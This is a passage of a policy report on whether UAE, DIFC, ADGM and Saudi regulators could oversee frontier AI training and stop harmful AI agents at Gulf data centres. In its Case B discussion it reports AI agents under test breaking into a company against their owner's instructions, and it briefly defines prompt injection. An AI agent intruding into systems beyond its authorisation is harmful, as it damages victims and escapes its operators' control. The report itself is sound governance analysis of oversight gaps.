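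In October the authority's chairman, Al Olama, said that no government AI agent may make a decision affecting a person's livelihood, according to Khaleej Times' *'No $ sign on human life'* (2026). Officials judged that about 70% of government services were suitable for some use of AI and excluded the rest. Every agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and what he called its "thoughts", and people and other agents audit it continuously. These controls are real oversight, but they cover only agents that the federal government itself uses.

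In August, Emarat Al Youm's *لحماية البيانات.. لجنة برلمانية توصي بإطار وطني موحد للحوكمة الرقمية* (2026) reported that a committee of the Federal National Council had found no clear national framework for using AI tools in official statistics and no binding programme to control what sensitive data civil servants enter into generative tools. The federal statistics centre replied that it did not use such tools in its statistical work and that regulating them was outside its remit. The committee may have done most of its research before June, but the centre's reply shows that a federal agency recently saw AI rules as another body's responsibility.

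### A data protection law without its regulations

The UAE PDPL is the closest thing the country has to a general law on private companies that develop or run AI. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law Concerning the Protection of Personal Data* (2021) defines an establishment to include companies that the federal government or an emirate wholly owns or holds shares in, so being close to a ruler does not exempt G42. Government bodies are exempt, as are government data and personal data held by security and judicial authorities. TII is part of an Abu Dhabi government council, so it would probably count as an exempt government body.

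Companies under the law must keep records of how they process personal data and hand them to the Data Office on request. They must assess the risks before using technology that seriously threatens privacy, and report breaches. The law took effect on 2 January 2022, but the parts that would make these duties enforceable are still missing:

- The Cabinet missed its deadline for the implementing regulations, which was six months from September 2021.
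- Companies get six months to comply, counted from the day the regulations come out, so that period has not begun.
- The regulations were also to set the deadline for reporting a breach.
- A separate Cabinet decision must define the violations and penalties, on a proposal from the Data Office's director general.

The last step depends on the Data Office, which barely existed. The UAE government's *Federal Decree by Law of 2021 Establishing of the Emirates Data Office* (2021) gave it the power, on paper, to investigate companies and hear complaints. Chambers' *Doing Business In... 2026* (2026), a guide for foreign investors, says the office can audit companies, issue compliance notices and impose "significant fines". At best, the guide describes the regulator the UAE intended to have.

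Even a fully working Data Office would have had limited inspection powers. A company has to give it processing records, but other information only after a decision by a judicial authority. The president would appoint the office's director general by decree, with no fixed term and no stated grounds for dismissal, and a company that objected to a decision would have to complain first to the same director general. The government's web page *Data protection laws* describes the UAE PDPL as the first federal law that it drafted in partnership with major technology companies.

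### The laws that do carry penalties

Other federal laws have working penalties, but each applies to AI only where AI enters a field that the state already regulates.

| Field | Who can act | What they can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Cybercrime | Police and public prosecutors | Break-ins, illegal content and interference with computer systems |
| Banking and payments | The central bank | Licensed firms and, since a 2025 law, technology companies that help provide financial services |
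| Health | Federal and emirate health authorities | Patient data and AI tools used in treatment |
| Telecoms | TDRA | Licensed networks such as e& and du |

The central bank can impose the heaviest fines, up to 1 billion dirhams (about $270 million). The health rules come closest to requiring that AI be tested before it is used. According to Latham & Watkins, an AI application that processes Abu Dhabi patients' data needs authorisation from the emirate's health department, and Dubai's health authority requires independent validation and a risk assessment. These rules would apply if a hospital bought a model trained at Stargate UAE, but not to the training itself. A regulator that barred the model from hospitals could not stop its developer from selling it to other customers.

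The telecoms regulator licenses the companies that carry data to and from a data centre, but not the computing inside it. The June reorganisation did not fully settle how responsibilities are divided between the regulator and the new authority. The law firm Morgan Lewis could not tell which of the two will supervise internet-connected devices.

Cybersecurity regulation is harder to describe because much of it is secret. The Cabinet created the UAE Cyber Security Council in November 2020 to write national strategy and policy and prepare the country's response to attacks. It is a coordinating body, and no published law gives it the power to enter a private data centre, fine its owner or order a shutdown. The National Electronic Security Authority, which later became the Signals Intelligence Agency, has a stronger legal basis because a federal decree-law founded it in 2012. It set security standards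 for government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, and a large AI campus could well count as critical. But it is part of the national security apparatus, and the UAE's national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun, controls G42.

### Case A on the Abu Dhabi campus

If OpenAI started a frontier training run at Stargate UAE, no federal law would require OpenAI, G42 or Core42 to tell any official about it, however large the run. An official who learned of it another way would have to use the UAE PDPL, which would apply because the training data would almost certainly include personal information about people in the UAE. The law covers foreign companies that process such information. OpenAI would be the controller, which decides how to use the data, and Core42 would be a processor if it handled the data on OpenAI's behalf.

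OpenAI would probably have to assess the privacy risks before training began, but the law doesn't require it to send the assessment to anyone. The Data Office, or the AI and Data Authority if it inherits the office's powers, could ask for the processing records and seek a judicial decision to get more. The records would show what kinds of personal data OpenAI was using, who had access to them and how it was protecting them, but not whether the model could help someone design a weapon. Consent wouldn't be much of an obstacle either, because the law waives it for information that people have made public themselves.

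Stopping the run is harder still. A person can object to the processing of their own data, but this affects only that person's records, not the model. The law also requires processors to follow the regulator's instructions, so a bold official might order Core42 to suspend its work for OpenAI. The order would have to be based on protecting personal data, and without a Cabinet decision on penalties, it is unclear what would happen if Core42 ignored it. Abu Dhabi's AI council, AIATC, has influence over the site but no published power to halt work there.

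Some senior officials want outsiders to test such models. Faisal Al Bannai, who heads ATRC, said in October that a model's maker should not be solely responsible for declaring it safe, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE official calls for independent AI safety checks amid rapid advances* (2026). At present an outside tester would need OpenAI's consent. If TII trained the model instead, the UAE PDPL would probably not apply either, because of its exemption for government bodies.

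### Case B on the same campus

If a tenant's AI agents break into a company in Europe, federal law gives officials much broader powers, because unauthorised access to a computer system is a crime. Once the victim complains, the police can open an investigation, and prosecutors can order searches and seize machines and logs. The cybercrime law also punishes people who hide or tamper with digital evidence, so a data-centre manager who deleted it could be prosecuted.

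But nobody at the data centre has to report the break-in. The UAE PDPL requires companies to report breaches of personal data that they control, so the duty falls on the company that the agents broke into, not on the tenant who ran them. If the European victim held data about people in the UAE, it might have to report to the Data Office. The office's founding law would keep that report confidential, along with anything the tenant sent, which would make it harder for the victim to learn what had gone wrong.

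The investigation would probably start slowly, because a foreign police force would have to ask for help through Interpol or a formal legal request, and such requests commonly take weeks or months. By then the tenant might have routinely overwritten its logs, since no general federal rule requires a company to keep records of what its AI agents do. The government's control tower would help only if the agents belonged to the government.

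Prosecutors would then have to identify an offender. Hacking laws are written for people who break in intentionally, but the intruders in the Hugging Face incident were agents that OpenAI was testing. Emirati law can hold a company responsible for crimes that its managers or representatives commit on its behalf, but it is unclear whether this extends to software acting against its owner's instructions. The victim could sue for damages instead, though compensation would come long after the attack had ended. Latham & Watkins think the civil code's negligence rules could apply to badly designed or supervised AI systems, and a revised code has been in force since June 2026.

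The quickest legal way to stop the attack on the day is through Core42's contract with the customer. Core42 could cut off a customer for misuse if its terms allow this, as cloud companies' terms usually do. The Cyber Security Council could urge Core42 to act quickly. Prosecutors could seize the servers, but hospitals or ministries might be using the same machines.

### Stopping a project without a law

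In both cases a phone call from the ruler of Abu Dhabi or Sheikh Tahnoun would still be the fastest remedy, but only a handful of people can make that call. An engineer at the AI and Data Authority alarmed by a training run would have to persuade his chairman to raise it with Abu Dhabi's leadership, and an official in that position may want to be quite sure before doing so. A statutory power to suspend a run would let a fairly junior inspector act on a suspicion.

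Informal orders would also leave developers unsure what they must do to restart. A developer might claim damages if G42 breached its contract by switching off the machines. Companies that expect such intervention could reasonably ask for a written procedure, even a strict one.

The president could turn such an instruction into law with a decree-law. For data protection, the Cabinet could act without a new decree-law, because the UAE PDPL already leaves the regulations and penalties to Cabinet decisions. The Cabinet has had this power since 2021, and AI has been on its agenda. On 25 November 2026 it approved FedAI, a platform for AI in federal services, which the prime minister hopes will help build the world's "fastest, most efficient government", according to The National's *UAE unveils FedAI platform to build 'fastest, most efficient government'* (2026). Two months earlier Al Olama, who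 now chairs the body that would have to draft any stricter rules, told an audience in Dubai that an excessive focus on regulation can overshadow the benefits of AI (Khaleej Times' *Excessive focus on AI regulation can overshadow its practical benefits* (2026)).

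## The DIFC and ADGM free zones as separate regulators

Unlike the mainland, the DIFC in Dubai and ADGM in Abu Dhabi each have a data protection law in force and a data commissioner who fines companies for breaking it. The DIFC has also issued a binding regulation on AI systems. If the UAE has the beginnings of an independent AI regulator, they are probably in these free zones.

### How a zone leaves part of federal law

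Article 121 of the constitution lets the federation create financial free zones and exempt them from certain federal laws, according to *Legal Framework*, a page by the Dubai Financial Services Authority (DFSA), the DIFC's financial regulator. The federation used that power in *Federal Law No. (8) of 2004 on Financial Free Zones* (UAE Legislation, 2004). A federal decree creates each zone, the Cabinet sets its location and size, and the emirate issues regulations to replace the federal civil and commercial law that does not apply there. Federal inspectors can check that a zone complies with the 2004 law and report to the Cabinet.

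The DIFC has written its own civil and commercial statutes, while ADGM applies English common law directly. The courts of both zones work in English, with judges recruited largely from common-law countries.

Whether a federal AI rule applies in the two zones can depend on whether it is criminal or civil. The federal cybercrime law applies in both. The UAE PDPL does not, because it exempts companies in free zones that have their own data law. A future federal duty to report training runs would be harder to classify. If the only penalty were an administrative fine, a company in a zone could argue that the duty was a commercial rule and did not bind it. That argument would fail if the president and the Supreme Council made the breach a crime.

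### Regulation 10

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, as ruler of Dubai, enacted the DIFC's current data protection law in 2020, according to the Global CBPR Forum's *DIFC Annex A*. Regulation 10 under that law, on "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems", came into force on 1 September 2023. It covers any machine-based system that operates with some autonomy, can process personal data and generates output from that data, but not software that only follows fixed human instructions (DIFC, *Data Protection Regulations*, 2023).

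Data protection law usually puts responsibility on whoever decides how to use the data. With AI it can be hard to say who that is, so Regulation 10 places the main responsibility on the "deployer", the person or company that authorises the system's operation or benefits from it. An "operator" that runs the system on the deployer's behalf has the lesser duties of a processor. The official guidance compares the system to an employee, whose employer can be liable for their actions.

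When people first use an application that relies on such a system, the deployer or operator must tell them what the system does with personal data, what limits humans have set on it and what safeguards it has. Anyone with a relevant interest can ask for a register of the system's uses, which must cover whether it makes decisions alone and which outsiders receive the data. Companies may redact some of their evidence to protect trade secrets, but the commissioner can demand the full version.

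The strictest part concerns high-risk processing, a category that includes new technology that materially increases the risk to people's data or rights. Nobody may offer or use a system commercially for this unless:

- the commissioner has established audit and certification requirements;
- the system meets them;
- it processes personal data only for purposes that humans have defined or approved;
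- the deployer or operator has appointed an Autonomous Systems Officer, with a status similar to that of a data protection officer.

Taha (2026), in *AI Regulation In The DIFC*, joins these conditions with "or", but the regulation requires all four. Read literally, the regulation therefore banned every high-risk use until the commissioner had set the requirements. Sources disagree about when he did. In January 2026, Taha still expected the guidance later that year, whereas *A Guide to AI Regulation in the DIFC*, by the compliance consultancy Waystone, describes a published certification framework. According to *DIFC Regulation 10*, by the software vendor Vanta, full enforcement began in January 2026. The sources may be describing different documents, but a company trying to comply would have had reason to be confused.

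An advisory committee helps the commissioner design the certification scheme. The Global Privacy Assembly's *B3. Dubai International Financial Centre* (2024) names privacy organisations and other data protection authorities as members. Their expertise suits a rule about personal data, but deciding whether a model can help someone make a pathogen requires different expertise.

In June 2026 the DIFC proposed adding "safety" to the principles that systems must follow. Companies would have to assess risks of harm, including physical harm, according to Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy Proposed Changes to the DIFC Data Protection Regulations*. If no suitable code or certificate exists for a system, the commissioner could ask for an impact assessment or convene a body to review and audit the system. He could also recognise certificates from outside the zone. The consultation closed on 18 July.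 Even with these changes, the rule would apply only to systems that process personal data, which include nearly every large language model.

### What the commissioners have fined

Most fines under the DIFC's data law are small. The law's schedule set them at $10,000 to $100,000 for each type of breach (Khan and Khan, 2025, *Data Protection and Privacy 2025*), and an amendment in July 2025 raised some of them. Failing to assess the risks before high-risk processing can now bring a fine of $50,000, up from $20,000 (Baker McKenzie, *Dubai International Financial Centre Updates Data Protection Law*). The commissioner can also impose an unlimited general fine for flagrant or repeated breaches. A company can object to the commissioner and then go to the DIFC Courts.

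The DIFC's Commissioner of Data Protection often issues small fines. DIFC's *Supervision & Enforcement* lists 173 final fine notices in 2023 and 64 in 2024, mostly for failing to renew a registration, submit an annual assessment or answer an inquiry. Baker McKenzie's *Regulators, Enforcement Priorities and Penalties* (2024) gives a total of 323 fines for 2023, but appears to add 150 preliminary notices to the 173 final ones. The DIFC does not publish the amounts. It carried out 331 inspections in 2024, but these run automatically through an online portal. It had three full investigations under way that year, and its figures include no fine under Regulation 10.

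Jacques Visser, the commissioner, has told companies that he does not expect to impose large fines for minor breaches and will keep general fines for exceptional cases. Baker McKenzie links this approach to the DIFC Authority's aim of attracting business. The DIFC's president appoints the commissioner after consulting the Authority's board. The DIFC calls the commissioner's office independent, but in 2026 Visser was also chief legal officer of the Authority, which markets the zone.

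Since July 2025, people have been able to sue a company directly in the DIFC Courts for breaking the zone's data protection law. Before that, they had to complain to the commissioner first (DLA Piper, 2025). Victims can now seek redress even if the regulator is lenient, an option few other laws in the country offer.

ADGM's Data Protection Regulations of 2021 follow European law closely. The commissioner can fine a company up to $28 million and order it to change how it handles data. The company can ask the ADGM Courts to review a fine. ADGM has no equivalent of Regulation 10. The closest recent measure from its financial regulator is a set of cyber risk rules, which financial firms had to follow from 31 January 2026, according to Apex Group (2025).

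ADGM's *Regulatory Actions*, its public list of data cases, had only two entries in December 2026. In June 2023 the commissioner ordered VentureRock Global to correct failings in its data security but did not fine it. In May 2024 he fined Okadoc Technologies, a health-technology start-up, $20,000.

ADGM's *Penalty Notice Issued Under Section 55(1)* (2024) gives the commissioner's full reasons in the Okadoc case. An employee who had received notice of dismissal asked for all the personal data the company held on her. Okadoc missed the two-month deadline, then told her that she already had access to her email and Google Drive. She complained in February 2023. Okadoc did not answer two of the commissioner's emails, so he issued a formal order in July. In August the employee, who had settled her employment dispute with Okadoc, withdrew her complaint. The commissioner's office continued anyway,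 saying that it was investigating compliance with the law and had no interest in the settlement.

Okadoc had set up in ADGM as a condition of start-up funding from the Abu Dhabi Investment Office, a government body. So the commissioner fined a company that another part of the government had supported, and publicly explained why. That is better evidence of independence than most Gulf regulators have produced. But the fine was less than a thousandth of the maximum, Okadoc had no evident connection to the ruling family, and the case took fifteen months.

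The financial regulators have imposed much heavier penalties. Besides the DFSA's fines on Abraaj, ADGM's financial regulator fined the cryptocurrency group Hayvn $8.85 million, cancelled its permission to operate and barred its former chief executive indefinitely, according to Arabian Business' *Abu Dhabi Global Market*. Hayvn and Abraaj were private companies with no sovereign owner to defend them.

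### Which AI companies the zones can reach

The Abu Dhabi AI campus is outside both zones, but some of the companies behind it have a presence in ADGM. ADGM's *MGX Fund I LP* and *MGX I CO-INVESTMENT LP* list two funds that MGX Fund Management Limited runs from an office in the zone. Both are "qualified investor funds", which are for wealthy and professional investors and have lighter rules. G42's asset management company also appears on ADGM's register of financial firms. The register does not show whether G42's parent company or Core42 is also an ADGM company.

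These registrations let the financial regulator ask MGX's manager about its finances, its directors, how it values its holdings and how it handles conflicts of interest, such as those that could arise from owning shares in three competing AI developers. The data commissioner could ask what personal information the manager keeps about investors and staff. Neither could use MGX's minority stakes to demand a model's test results from OpenAI or Anthropic.

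If G42's parent company were in ADGM, it would also fall under the Registration Authority, which registers companies there. In 2025 the authority gained a single enforcement regime covering every entity under ADGM's commercial laws (EnterpriseAM's *ADGM introduces new fine and enforcement framework*). It can fine a licensed company up to $54 million, suspend or cancel its licence and disqualify its directors, according to RegAlert's *Enforcement and Disqualification Manual* (2025). These powers could stop a company from trading, but the authority can use them only when a company breaches company or licensing rules, and running a dangerous model does not breach those rules.

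The DIFC's data law can also apply to the campus, though less directly. Hadef & Partners' *An Analysis of Adopted Amendments to the DIFC Data Protection Law* explains that a supplier outside the zone must follow the law when it processes personal data under a stable arrangement with a company inside. If a bank in the DIFC sent customers' records to a model running at Stargate UAE, the model's host could therefore come under the commissioner's authority, but only for those records.

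### Cases A and B inside the zones

In case A, suppose the developer sets up its local company in the DIFC and rents chips at Stargate UAE for a frontier training run. The DIFC's data law applies to companies incorporated there wherever they process data, and Regulation 10 expressly covers personal data used to enable a system's "learning processes". The developer would have to register its processing with the commissioner within 30 days of starting, which is more than the mainland requires. But a run of 10²⁶ operations on the campus's first 200 MW would take around three weeks, so the model could be finished before the form was due. The form covers categories of personal data and does not include computing power.

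Once the commissioner knew, he could send the developer questions and fine it for not answering. After upholding a complaint, he could order the developer to stop a particular use of data and impose a large general fine if it disobeyed. He could not ask whether the model helps users write malicious code, unless the proposed "safety" principle covers this. The ban on uncertified high-risk systems applies to commercial use, so it would probably take effect only after training.

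A developer in ADGM would face similar duties over personal data and a larger maximum fine than in the DIFC, but not the DIFC's AI regulation. ADGM's data protection commissioner could investigate whether the training data was lawful and might order changes, but the company could finish the training run before the investigation ended.

Responsibility in Case B is easier to assign under DIFC rules than under Emirati criminal law, which may struggle with agents that acted against their owner's instructions. Regulation 10 makes the deployer responsible for how its system processes personal data, whether or not it chose the purpose. If a DIFC company's agents copied customer records from a firm in Europe, the commissioner could treat the company as responsible for those records, and the customers could try to sue it in the DIFC Courts. The company might argue that it obtained the data inadvertently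 and so, under another rule, is only its temporary custodian. Even then, the company would have to try to find the owner, notify it and offer to return the data within 30 days.

None of this would stop an ongoing attack. The DIFC had no regulator responsible for cybersecurity when Baker McKenzie reviewed its arrangements in December 2024, so the victim would have to go to the Dubai police. In ADGM the Registration Authority could suspend the company's licence, but that would not disconnect the servers, which would probably be outside the zone. The police and prosecutors would have to act there too, with the same delays over foreign requests and missing logs as on the mainland.

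### A zone for AI

The objection that the zones' powers are too narrow is the easier one to answer, because the Cabinet sets each zone's boundaries and has already extended ADGM to Al Reem Island. A zone that wants to change its location or area submits a request with its reasons, under UAE Legislation's *Cabinet Resolution of 2007 Regarding the Executive Regulations of Federal Law* (2007). The Cabinet could in principle add the AI campus to ADGM, whose board could then require notice of large training runs and tests before release. Its decisions would come with published reasons, and experienced judges could review them. ADGM already has notice requirements, testing, published reasons and judicial review for data or finance.

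Companies' incentives are a bigger problem. A bank accepts strict supervision in the DIFC partly because its clients and home regulators want it. An AI developer gains little with customers abroad by passing an inspection in Abu Dhabi, and if complying became expensive, it could rent chips on the mainland a few kilometres away. A strict zone would work only if the federal government imposed similar rules outside it, or if the Cabinet put all large data centres inside it.

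Judges in both zones can overturn a regulator's decision, but they cannot strike down the law that created the regulator. Each zone's institutions also remain subject to the emirate's ruler. Dubai's dismissal of its first financial regulators in 2004 is the usual example. In September 2021 Sheikh Mohammed, as ruler of Dubai, abolished by decree the institute behind the DIFC's joint arbitration centre with the London Court of International Arbitration and moved its work to a centre outside the zone. Lawyers had no warning, and companies whose contracts named the old centre had to work out where their disputes would now go.

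The DIFC kept its banks and courts after that decree, and Dubai has strong commercial reasons not to issue such decrees often. That is reassuring enough for arbitration, but an AI regulator in ADGM would be in a weaker position because its most important cases would involve G42, and the ruler who could abolish it is the brother of G42's chairman.

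## Legal powers in Saudi Arabia: SDAIA, the telecoms regulator and the cybersecurity authority

Saudi Arabia has no free zone with its own common-law courts, so a data centre there cannot avoid part of national law through its choice of location. Neom's planners have long discussed separate laws for the development, where HUMAIN and DataVolt are building at Oxagon, but they have published no code that would exempt a company from the national regulators. Three of these could regulate AI work at the site: the AI authority SDAIA, the telecoms regulator CST and the cybersecurity authority NCA. SDAIA has the broadest mandate for AI. NCA holds the power to enter a data centre and switch machines off, but it has no mandate to judge AI models.

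### Where each agency's authority comes from

The royal order that founded SDAIA in 2019 linked it directly to the prime minister, according to Amlak's *Royal Decrees*. That December the Cabinet passed Resolution 292, which, according to the law firm Gowling WLG, made SDAIA the main authority for regulating, developing and overseeing data and AI.

Besides regulating, SDAIA operates the government's data infrastructure through one branch and promotes AI research and deployment through another, according to *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026), a report by the advisory firm DGA Group. Its broad oversight mandate does not by itself let it issue fines. In practice it enforces mainly through the personal data law, according to the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*.

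CST's current powers come from a 2022 law on communications and information technology. A provider that breaks the law can have its licence suspended or be fined up to 25 million riyals ($6.7 million), Saudi Gazette reported. CST also writes the rules for cloud services and data centres, and cloud companies that run data centres in the country must register with it. These rules cover aspects of the service a provider sells, such as how it protects customers' content, but not the models its customers train. CST describes its July 2026 guide to AI for technology companies as non-binding.

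Two other bodies could affect an AI developer through its customers. The Digital Government Authority, founded in 2021, sets standards for ministries' digital services, cloud operations and purchasing, so it could keep a risky model out of government offices. The central bank could likewise keep it out of banks, though the developer could still sell the model elsewhere.

NCA is much closer to the security services. Under its statute (National Cybersecurity Authority, 2017), it reports to the king, and its board includes the heads of state security and general intelligence, the vice-minister of interior and an assistant minister of defence. NCA decides which infrastructure counts as critical, writes security rules and checks whether organisations follow them. It must also encourage investment in the cybersecurity industry and may set up companies, so it has some of the mixed duties that critics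 object to in Abu Dhabi's AI council.

Government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure have had to follow NCA's Essential Cybersecurity Controls since 2018. By January 2026, NCA had also issued controls for other private companies, according to BSA Law's *Saudi Arabia Issues New Non-CNI Cybersecurity Controls For The Private Sector* (2026). The full set applies to companies with more than 250 full-time employees or annual revenue above 200 million riyals ($53 million), according to CMS's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia issues new Cybersecurity Controls for the Private Sector*. A company renting out 50 MW of advanced AI chips would easily exceed the revenue threshold.

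### Inspections, fines and emergency shutdowns

For its first seven years NCA could write rules but could not fine anyone for breaking them. Royal Decree M/117 of December 2024 changed that. The text published by the National Cybersecurity Authority (2024) contains these powers:

- Inspectors can examine networks, computer systems, software and the data they hold, and can seize or copy any of it.
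- NCA can summon anyone for questioning about a violation, and withholding information from it is itself a violation.
- The governor can suspend or shut down a system that breaks the rules when the matter is urgent.
- A committee can issue warnings, suspend a service, revoke a licence or impose a fine of up to 25 million riyals.

The emergency power matters most for AI. An order takes effect on the day the company receives it. NCA must refer the case to the committee within three working days, and the committee has ten more to decide. If it misses that deadline, the company can go to the Administrative Court, but nothing in the decree lifts the shutdown in the meantime. No published law gives any federal body in the UAE a comparable power over a private data centre.

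A shutdown would also hurt more than the maximum fine, which is about 2% of the $293 million that a state fund agreed to lend HUMAIN for its first large batch of chips.

Under the decree, NCA's board appoints the committee that hears the cases NCA prosecutes, so a company gets its first independent hearing only on appeal. The decree exempts "public entities" from the penalties but does not define the term. The exemption clearly covers SDAIA, so NCA could not fine it for a badly secured system but could still order the system shut down. HUMAIN is a company, so it is probably not exempt, but its lawyers could argue that state ownership makes it a public entity.

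The board must also publish a table matching violations to penalties. From 24 June to 24 July 2026, NCA consulted on a draft, and Digital Policy Alert's *Classification of cybersecurity violations and their corresponding penalties* (2026) lists the responses as still under review. It is unclear whether the committee can impose fines before the table is final.

The decree requires NCA's board to write rules on rewarding people who report violations and keeping their names secret, which could help the authority learn of violations. A foreign engineer at Oxagon who saw a developer ignoring security rules could then report it confidentially, possibly for a reward. The scheme would not cover a developer that skipped safety tests, because no cybersecurity rule requires those tests.

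### The personal data law

The Saudi PDPL is the law that SDAIA can enforce itself. It came into force in September 2023, and companies had a year to comply (Meenagh, Koroleva and Tucker, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Law*). It covers all processing of personal data inside the country, and foreign companies' processing of data about people who live there. A foreign developer that trained a model at Oxagon on scraped web pages would therefore be subject to it even if none of the pages were about Saudis.

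Most breaches can bring a warning or a fine of up to 5 million riyals ($1.3 million), doubled for repeat offenders. Disclosing sensitive data to cause harm or for personal gain can bring two years in prison. A court can confiscate the proceeds of a breach, and victims can claim compensation.

SDAIA's committees have issued 48 decisions under the data protection law, on matters such as unlawful data collection and weak security. *Saudi Arabia's data protection authority steps up enforcement*, published by the International Association of Privacy Professionals, calls these the first substantive wave of cases. SDAIA's enforcement record is better than that of the UAE's federal Data Office. But none of the cases is known to have involved a state-owned company, so the record is evidence that SDAIA's procedures work but doesn't establish that it is independent.

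On 6 October 2026 SDAIA proposed changes to the law's implementing regulations and gave the public until 5 November to comment. The changes would take effect 60 days after SDAIA published the final version. Several of them would matter to AI companies, according to Akin's *Saudi Data And AI Authority Proposes Amendments To Implementing Regulations* (2026):

- Companies would have to store personal data inside Saudi Arabia, although they could still transfer it abroad under the existing rules.
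- They would have to report every data breach to SDAIA within 72 hours, even a harmless one.
- They would have to assess the privacy risks of using "emerging technologies", which the draft leaves undefined.
- They would have to answer SDAIA's questions within 20 business days.

The storage rule is the most disputed. A foreign company that collects data through an app may never "transfer" it out of the country in the legal sense, because the data was never there. National Law Review points out that such a company might have to keep a copy in Saudi Arabia and that the draft does not explain how the rule fits with the existing transfer system. In *Saudi Arabia's Proposed PDPL Implementing Regulation Amendments* (2026), Gowling WLG asks where an AI service "stores" data when its parts run in several countries. A local copy would give inspectors data to examine, but it would also give the state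 easier access to data about people it might want to watch.

### Guidance on AI

SDAIA has written many documents specifically about AI, but none of those in force is binding by itself. In Al-Eqtisadiah's *السعودية تطور أكثر من 12 أداة للحوكمة وتنظيم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an SDAIA adviser counted more than 12 governance tools. CMS notes that such documents bind only when another law, such as the Saudi PDPL, gives them force.

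The AI Ethics Principles of September 2023 are the best known. They contain seven principles, including fairness, privacy, reliability and accountability, and sort AI systems into four tiers of risk:

- **Little or no risk**, such as a spam filter. There are no restrictions.
- **Limited risk.** The principles apply.
- **High risk**, meaning a serious threat to basic rights. The developer should have the system assessed before and after release.
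- **Unacceptable risk**, such as social profiling or exploiting children. The principles do not allow these systems.

The top tier is worded like a ban, but the document sets no penalty for ignoring it. Meenagh and colleagues knew of no power SDAIA had to enforce the principles. SDAIA can monitor compliance, invite companies to register voluntarily and give badges to those that do well. SDAIA could punish an offender only if the system also broke another law.

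The National AI Risk Management Framework is newer and more practical, but sources disagree about its date. Gowling WLG says SDAIA published it in April 2026, while Arab News, citing the state news agency, and DGA Group both date its launch to 14 July. The US International Trade Administration's undated notice *Saudi Arabia ICT* describes a released draft. Most likely, a draft came out in the spring and SDAIA launched the final version on 14 July.

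The framework is for public and private organisations of every size. Arab News counts four stages and Gowling WLG five, because Arab News combines assessing risks with treating them. Under the five-stage version, an organisation works as follows:

1. It describes the system, its permitted uses, its data and the points where a person has to check its work.
2. It lists the risks under seven headings, which include privacy, misinformation, malicious use and systems doing things nobody intended.
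3. It scores each risk from 1 to 4 for likelihood and from 1 to 4 for harm, and multiplies the two.
4. It decides whether to avoid, reduce, transfer or accept each risk, and names someone responsible for every safeguard.
5. It monitors the system, investigates incidents and repeats the process when something changes.

The framework's scoring works badly for rare disasters. A yearly chance below 1% scores 1 for likelihood, and the worst harm scores 4, so a system with a 0.5% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe gets a total of 4, which is classed as medium. Eight risks get the same rating in the framework's worked example, a government office using a language model to draft memos. A risk reaches the top band only if a catastrophe is at least 50% likely within a year. Many companies use similar grids, which work well enough for ordinary failures, but a frontier model developer could follow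 this one honestly and conclude that it had little to worry about.

The framework also sets no performance benchmarks or rules for testing models. Organisations assess themselves and decide how much of the remaining risk to accept.

### The draft Responsible AI Policy

SDAIA's draft Responsible AI Policy is much stricter. It would apply to government bodies, companies, non-profits and individuals that develop, use or publish AI in Saudi Arabia. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority closes consultation* (2026), SDAIA would publish a register sorting AI systems into critical, high, limited and minimal risk. Nobody could release a critical-risk system. Developers could release a high-risk system only after SDAIA had accredited their safety reports and technical test results. SDAIA would also receive incident reports and could suspend critical or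 high-risk systems.

These would be the first rules in either country to make a model's release depend on safety tests. The duties would apply first to large companies and those in high-risk sectors, presumably including HUMAIN.

The draft has weaknesses as a tool for overseeing frontier AI. It applies at release, so a developer could finish training and copy the weights abroad before needing permission. SDAIA would also need staff who can judge the test results, or it would accredit whatever developers submitted.

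The draft's last weakness is its legal basis for penalties. It mentions "deterrent measures" against companies that disobey, but the published summaries specify no fines. Under the Basic Law, the state can punish people only on the basis of Islamic law or a statute, and a policy is not a statute. NCA had been writing mandatory controls for years before a royal decree let it fine companies for ignoring them. SDAIA would probably need a similar decree or have to rely on the Saudi PDPL and on other regulators' licences.

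SDAIA consulted on the draft from 3 April to 3 May 2026. DGA Group says the consultation ran until June, but Access Partnership's *Saudi Arabia moves to operationalise responsible AI governance* (2026), written while it was open, also gives 3 May as the deadline. Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Responsible AI Policy* (2026) reports that SDAIA was still processing the responses, and no final version appears to have been published since.

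In September SDAIA's president, Abdullah Alghamdi, said the country was working on a comprehensive AI framework, according to Arab News' *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*. He may have meant this policy. The same month SDAIA's spokesman, Saeed Al Shahrani, told Asharq Al-Awsat that developers and operators are legally responsible for harm their systems cause, and that autonomous agents need registered emergency-stop mechanisms. But he also said SDAIA preferred "flexible regulation", with self-assessment tools for companies, over complicated bureaucratic procedures. A licence to release a model is such a procedure, so the final policy may be softer than the draft.

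### Two more drafts

The National Cybersecurity Authority (NCA) published draft AI Cybersecurity Guidelines in July 2026 and took comments until 5 August. The draft covers governance, defence, resilience and outside suppliers, and extends to AI agents, according to *NCA Launches Public Consultation on “AI Cybersecurity Guidelines”* (2026). The glossary in the Arabic draft includes model weights and prompt injection, a way of hijacking an AI system by hiding instructions in what it reads. The final version could therefore become the first Saudi document on protecting model weights.

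The National Cybersecurity Authority's (NCA) draft *AI Cybersecurity Controls* (2026) may be enforceable, although DGA Group calls the guidelines non-binding. Decree M/117 makes it a violation to disregard NCA's controls, standards "and guidelines", so, read literally, it could let NCA fine a company for ignoring them. The Arabic title on the draft's cover means "guidelines", while the English title suggests binding rules. NCA should clarify whether the document is binding in the final text, which it does not appear to have issued yet.

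The draft Global AI Hub Law, which CST put out for comment in April 2025, would create "data embassies", sites in Saudi Arabia where foreign governments or companies could keep data under foreign law. Despite its name, it does not regulate AI. A private hub would serve a single foreign government, and an extended hub would let a company provide services there under that government's law. In a virtual hub, an ordinary Saudi provider would host customers' data under the law of a chosen foreign state. According to CMS, the draft had not become law.

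If the law passed in this form, an American developer could argue that its work at a hub in Oxagon fell under American law, since model weights and training data are also data, and Saudi inspectors would lose much of the access that decree M/117 gives them. This would reassure developers who fear those inspectors. It would help with safety only if the foreign government took over the oversight, and the United States has not asked for that role in its published agreements with the Gulf.

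### Cases A and B at Oxagon

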